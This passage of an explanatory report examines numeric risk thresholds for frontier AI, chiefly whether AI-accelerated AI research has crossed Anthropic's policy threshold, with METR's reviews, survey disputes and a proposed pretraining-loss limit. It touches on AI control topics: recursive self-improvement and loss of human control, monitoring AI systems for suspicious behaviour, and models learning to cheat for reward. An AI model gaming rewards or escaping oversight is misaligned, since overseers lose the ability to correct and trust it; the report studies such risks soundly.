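| Central estimate | $67.9 billion |
| Defenders' use of AI cancels half of the added common crime | $43.1 billion |
| Defenders' use of AI cancels all of the added common crime | $18.25 billion |
| Cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion, not $500 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Cybercrime without AI costs $1 trillion | $135.8 billion |

Every figure is well above $1 billion, so Anterola and colleagues conclude that unrestricted public access to such a model exceeds the benchmark. Safeguards would have to cut the harm to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access to bring it below the benchmark. The researchers could not say whether any existing system for approving users achieves that.

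The comparison with $1 billion is weak, though, because the legal figure applies to a single incident, while the estimate adds up a year of mostly small crimes around the world. With a baseline of $500 billion, any technology that increased cybercrime by more than 0.2% would exceed the benchmark, as email surely does. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and treat $1 billion only as a reference point. They also chose their own illustrative values for the division among kinds of attack and the effect of each safeguard, to be replaced when better data are available.

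Their proposed threshold does not use the dollar figures. A company would have to add safeguards if its model completed the 32-step attack even once, within 100 million tokens and a number of attempts fixed in advance. No model had done this before 2026, and they argue that the difference between never and sometimes succeeding is harder to dispute than a cutoff such as 5 percent. Like the chip limits, this threshold is based on what the best products could do when it was set.

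The rule applies when the lower end of the confidence interval is above zero. This condition is meant to keep the verdict from depending on one lucky run, but it has no effect because, with the method used to calculate the interval, a single success is always enough to meet it. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a 5 percent chance of success on each attempt would trigger the rule 40 percent of the time in ten attempts and 92 percent of the time in 50, so a company that wanted to avoid the safeguards would prefer a short test. Regulators would have to set the same number of attempts for every company, not just require each company to announce its own number beforehand.

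### No number for biology

Anterola and colleagues applied the same formula to biological weapons, measuring harm in casualties instead of dollars, but could not produce a threshold they were willing to defend. Cybercrime happens constantly, so surveys and police reports give at least a rough idea of the number of attempts and what they cost. Biological attacks are so rare that there is hardly any record of them, and the researchers did not assign even illustrative values to the number of attempts or the harm from each.

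They did analyse the probability of success. An attacker has to complete every stage of an attack, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose there are four stages with success rates of 50, 10, 10 and 20 percent, and the first depends mainly on knowledge and the others on practical skill. The overall chance of success is 0.1 percent. A model that makes the first stage certain raises this to only 0.2 percent. A model that doubles the chances at each of the three practical stages raises it to 0.8 percent.

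Existing tests mostly measure knowledge, including the planning that Anthropic's uplift trial scored. Researchers have no agreed way to measure how much AI helps with some of the later stages. A high score on today's tests could therefore mean a small increase in danger or a large one. The multiplication can also understate the danger, because an attacker who fails at a stage one way may be able to complete it another way.

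Even if researchers could measure every stage, the threshold would still depend on a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous harm. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10 million people by one in a million, it would add 10 expected deaths a year, while an increase of one in 10,000 would add 1,000. OSHA had to extrapolate from deaths among heavily exposed benzene workers, but AI companies have no comparable deaths to extrapolate from.

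## Thresholds for AI that automates AI research

AI companies know far more about their own research than about biological attacks, because they have years of records on how quickly their models have improved. Partly for this reason, their thresholds for automated AI research are closer to being numeric than their thresholds for weapons. Anthropic, for example, calls for extra safeguards if AI doubles the pace of AI progress.

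Anthropic set a threshold for models that speed up AI research, which might not be dangerous in themselves, because faster research could make every other threat the company tracks develop very quickly. Safety work would also have less time to keep up. If research moved twice as fast, a six-month-old risk report would be as out of date as a year-old one is now.

The extreme case is "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this might increase the risk of people losing control of AI. The company had not reached that point when it published the essay, but its engineers were already shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025.

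### Anthropic's changing definition

From March 2025, Anthropic's policy had two levels. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate entry-level AI research. It reached the higher one if it could cause "dramatic acceleration", which meant two years of progress in one year, measured against the average rate from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year in that period, so the higher level required growth of roughly 1,000-fold in a year.

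If a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic would have to identify the main risks from the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like". The company still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for any new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so less depended on the decision.

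Two weeks later, the rewritten policy described the threshold as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either progress itself or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling progress.

Under the July 2026 text, Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two cases:

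- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, and automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Anthropic no longer uses the 2018–2024 average as its baseline. To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the best rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. This keeps the company from choosing an unusually slow period as its baseline, but outsiders can't calculate either rate without Anthropic's data.

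The current text has no lower level for entry-level work. Anthropic says in the same passage that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements.

### Double the progress and double the productivity

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient:

effective scale-up = 3 × 3 = 9

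Two years at that rate would give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold scale-up in one year. An 18-fold scale-up would be only about 1.3 years of progress at the original rate.

Doubling researchers' productivity achieves much less. If compute still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient for the total to reach 81, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one year. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI assistance doesn't give them more of it.

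Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. The speed of algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much. Applied to Anthropic's example, the model gives these figures:

| Researchers' productivity | Speed of algorithmic progress | Effective scale-up in a year | Overall rate of progress |
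|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.0 | 9-fold | 1.0 |
| 2 times | 1.4 | 14-fold | 1.2 |
| 4 times | 2.0 | 27-fold | 1.5 |
| 9 times | 3.0 | 81-fold | 2.0 |

Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain of roughly four to nine times at first, and perhaps ten times after several months, because researchers would use up the easier discoveries sooner. Anthropic staff have informally reported a productivity gain of about 12 times.

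That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and the model's weights are a guess. If labour's weight were two-thirds instead of half, a fivefold gain would be enough in the example. But the table shows why an eightfold rise in code isn't enough to determine whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's versions

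The other two companies each have a pair of thresholds for AI research:

| Company | Help with research | Automation or extreme speed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025 framework) | **High:** as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | **Critical:** a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
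| Google DeepMind (2025 framework) | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost |

OpenAI's High threshold is about researchers' productivity, an interpretation that Anthropic ruled out in April. Based on the table above, an assistant that roughly doubles a researcher's output would probably make overall progress only about 20 percent faster. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires progress five times as fast. In Anthropic's example, a year at that pace would mean a scale-up of about 59,000-fold. A company could therefore be well past Anthropic's threshold and still far from OpenAI's Critical threshold.

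Anterola and colleagues propose a floor based on the rate of progress. Using the same multiple for every company would be simpler than the current definitions, but it would also require a common baseline. If one company normally scales up fourfold a year and another ninefold, doubling the rate means fitting two years of normal scale-up into one, which is 16-fold for the first company and 81-fold for the second. If they then reach 20-fold and 60-fold, only the first has crossed the threshold, although the second is moving much faster.

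### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low because Opus 4.6 could not do the job of Anthropic's entry-level researchers. Models had reached top scores on most of the company's automated tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined the argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

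The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so respondents who put the chance at 45 percent would have given the same answer as those who put it at zero.

Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been judging a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It followed up selectively with people whose answers implied more risk, which could have biased the results towards lower risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, although it received only summaries of the conversations. METR also thought it plausible that the survey's title and framing nudged employees towards answers that made the model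 look less capable.

One of the five participants never directly answered the question, but Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected that this counted a missing response as a no. Anthropic was expected to correct the report.

METR also disputed the reasoning, arguing that progress might accelerate dramatically without AI fully replacing any researcher. For example, AI could run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, but still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested this, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

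### Measuring the trend

Anthropic also looks for acceleration in its models' test scores. It uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many tests on one scale. An analyst plots the scores against time, picks a date when progress may have sped up, and fits one line to the models before that date and another to those after. The ratio of the slopes is the acceleration.

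The estimated speedup can depend heavily on the date chosen for the break in the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's estimates range from 1.86 to 4.28 times the earlier rate. The low end is just below a doubling, while the high end means more than eight months of earlier progress in two months. Because so few models come after the break, one unusually good release can produce a steep line.

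By August, Anthropic's estimates were close to the threshold. In its public risk report, the company estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

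METR read both versions and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private one. It thought the public wording understated this. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

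A single result can't show clustering, although 1.97 against a threshold of 2 resembles a French firm's report of 49 employees. Anthropic also gave METR the figures used to calculate the result. The more serious problem is that readers of the public report could not tell whether the result was 1.97 or 1.2.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR reviewed the August report as part of a wider investigation, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

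The assessment concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Its estimates from the capabilities index were as follows:

| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
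| Range across other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The main estimate included models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that an earlier estimate without the newest internal models was about 1.7, and that the public models alone could look like a single jump at Mythos instead of a lasting change of pace. Outsiders trying to check this threshold would therefore tend to notice an acceleration late.

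METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

The policy also requires a link to automation. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If that share applies to the whole rise from 1 to 1.9, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

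Much of the evidence for these conclusions is secret. The agreement allowed Anthropic to redact non-public information, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That concern is sensible when the danger is speed itself, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

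Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the redacted version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. The public numbers alone don't establish that. The main estimate of the ratio is slightly below two, and it falls to about 1.7 if Anthropic's fastest earlier period was even 10 percent faster than METR's baseline.

### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic warned investors in its stock market prospectus of 26 October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

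*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared the three versions and found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. The day before the final version, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, but that it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on expected progress.

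Acting on a forecast makes sense here because test scores show how productive research was months ago, and a company that waits for them may adopt safeguards after the research they were meant to govern has taken place. But a forecast is even harder to check than a trend. The prospectus doesn't identify the future models or how much acceleration Anthropic expects, and METR could not publish the forecasts it saw.

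Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. Its policy lists measures the company plans to take:

- ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers
- records of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or other AI systems
- systematic tests of how Claude behaves, including examination of its internal workings
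- internal attempts to get past its safeguards that work better than those of the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses
- risk reports on all of this, with review by at least one outside expert

Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, before the determination. It recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from misusing its models, but it does not promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally.

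The threshold also defines the "highly capable" models to which Anthropic's conditional promises to delay apply. It's unclear whether a determination about future models triggers those promises now. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), Anthropic also said in the 2 November filing that it was considering a policy change to keep people in control of frontier development. It did not intend to let Claude develop frontier models entirely by itself without meaningful human oversight, even if that became possible. Anthropic's policy page showed no such change on 2 December.

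On 30 November Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The planned measures for this threshold don't include such a pause, although the company clarified in April that it could pause whenever it thought it should. A pause in general release also doesn't by itself stop a company from using new models in its own research, which is where the acceleration happens.

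Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause and set out principles for legislation in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

### A proposed limit on pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits on pretraining loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower number is better. For each token, it depends on the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

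loss = −ln(p)

A model that gives the correct token a 50 percent chance has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one that gives it a 60 percent chance has a loss of 0.51. Developers average the loss over a large amount of text. Under a limit on loss, a company would agree not to train a model with an average loss below a fixed number.

Such a limit would avoid the main weakness of compute thresholds, because more efficient pretraining still lowers loss. Developers can also predict loss fairly well from smaller training runs, so a company would often know in advance that a planned model was likely to cross the limit.

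The same month, OpenAI published its record of loss on its own code in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. METR analysed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Based on the usual relationship between compute and loss, the decline should have slowed. A limit that would have allowed two years of progress at the old pace would be reached in about three and a half months at the new one.

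That sevenfold figure is also a reason to be careful with rate-of-progress thresholds. METR's estimate for Anthropic was about twofold, but it used a different measure at a different company. If both companies promised to act when progress doubled, one could easily cross the threshold as measured by loss, while test scores left it unclear whether the other had crossed.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected to Pachocki's proposal in December, in the post that disclosed how little compute many Claude models had used. His main objection was that pretraining loss does not capture reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. In the comparison described earlier, a loss limit would have rated the three Claude Sonnet models as equally advanced, despite their different capability scores, and GPT-4.5 as more advanced than o3, which scored higher.

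Kaplan also argued that choices about measurement can shift the loss. One such choice is how a developer splits text into tokens. A loss of 0.5 per character is 2.0 per token when tokens average four characters and 2.5 when they average five, although the model predicts the text equally well. Measuring per character removes that difference, but the companies would still have to agree on the text. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, which competitors can't see. A public text could end up in training data, and models would then predict it well because they had memorised it.

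Third, he worried that a limit might push developers towards riskier training. A company at the limit could keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning, much as Nvidia gave its H20 chip faster memory when export rules limited only computing power. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so it can teach a model to cheat when cheating earns the reward.

These objections are strong against using loss alone, but weaker against using it alongside a measure of overall capability. The capability index counts the gains from reinforcement learning, although METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much its results can depend on method. A company could evade a limit on either measure alone more easily than a limit on both. Anthropic and OpenAI are also competitors, so each has reason to prefer a limit that would constrain the other more.

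Neither Pachocki nor Kaplan appears to have proposed a number for the limit, and the companies had apparently not agreed by early December on who would check it. An outside evaluator such as METR could check it, but would have to run the unreleased models on a secret text that no developer had trained on. METR did not have unrestricted access to such models during its eleven weeks at Anthropic.
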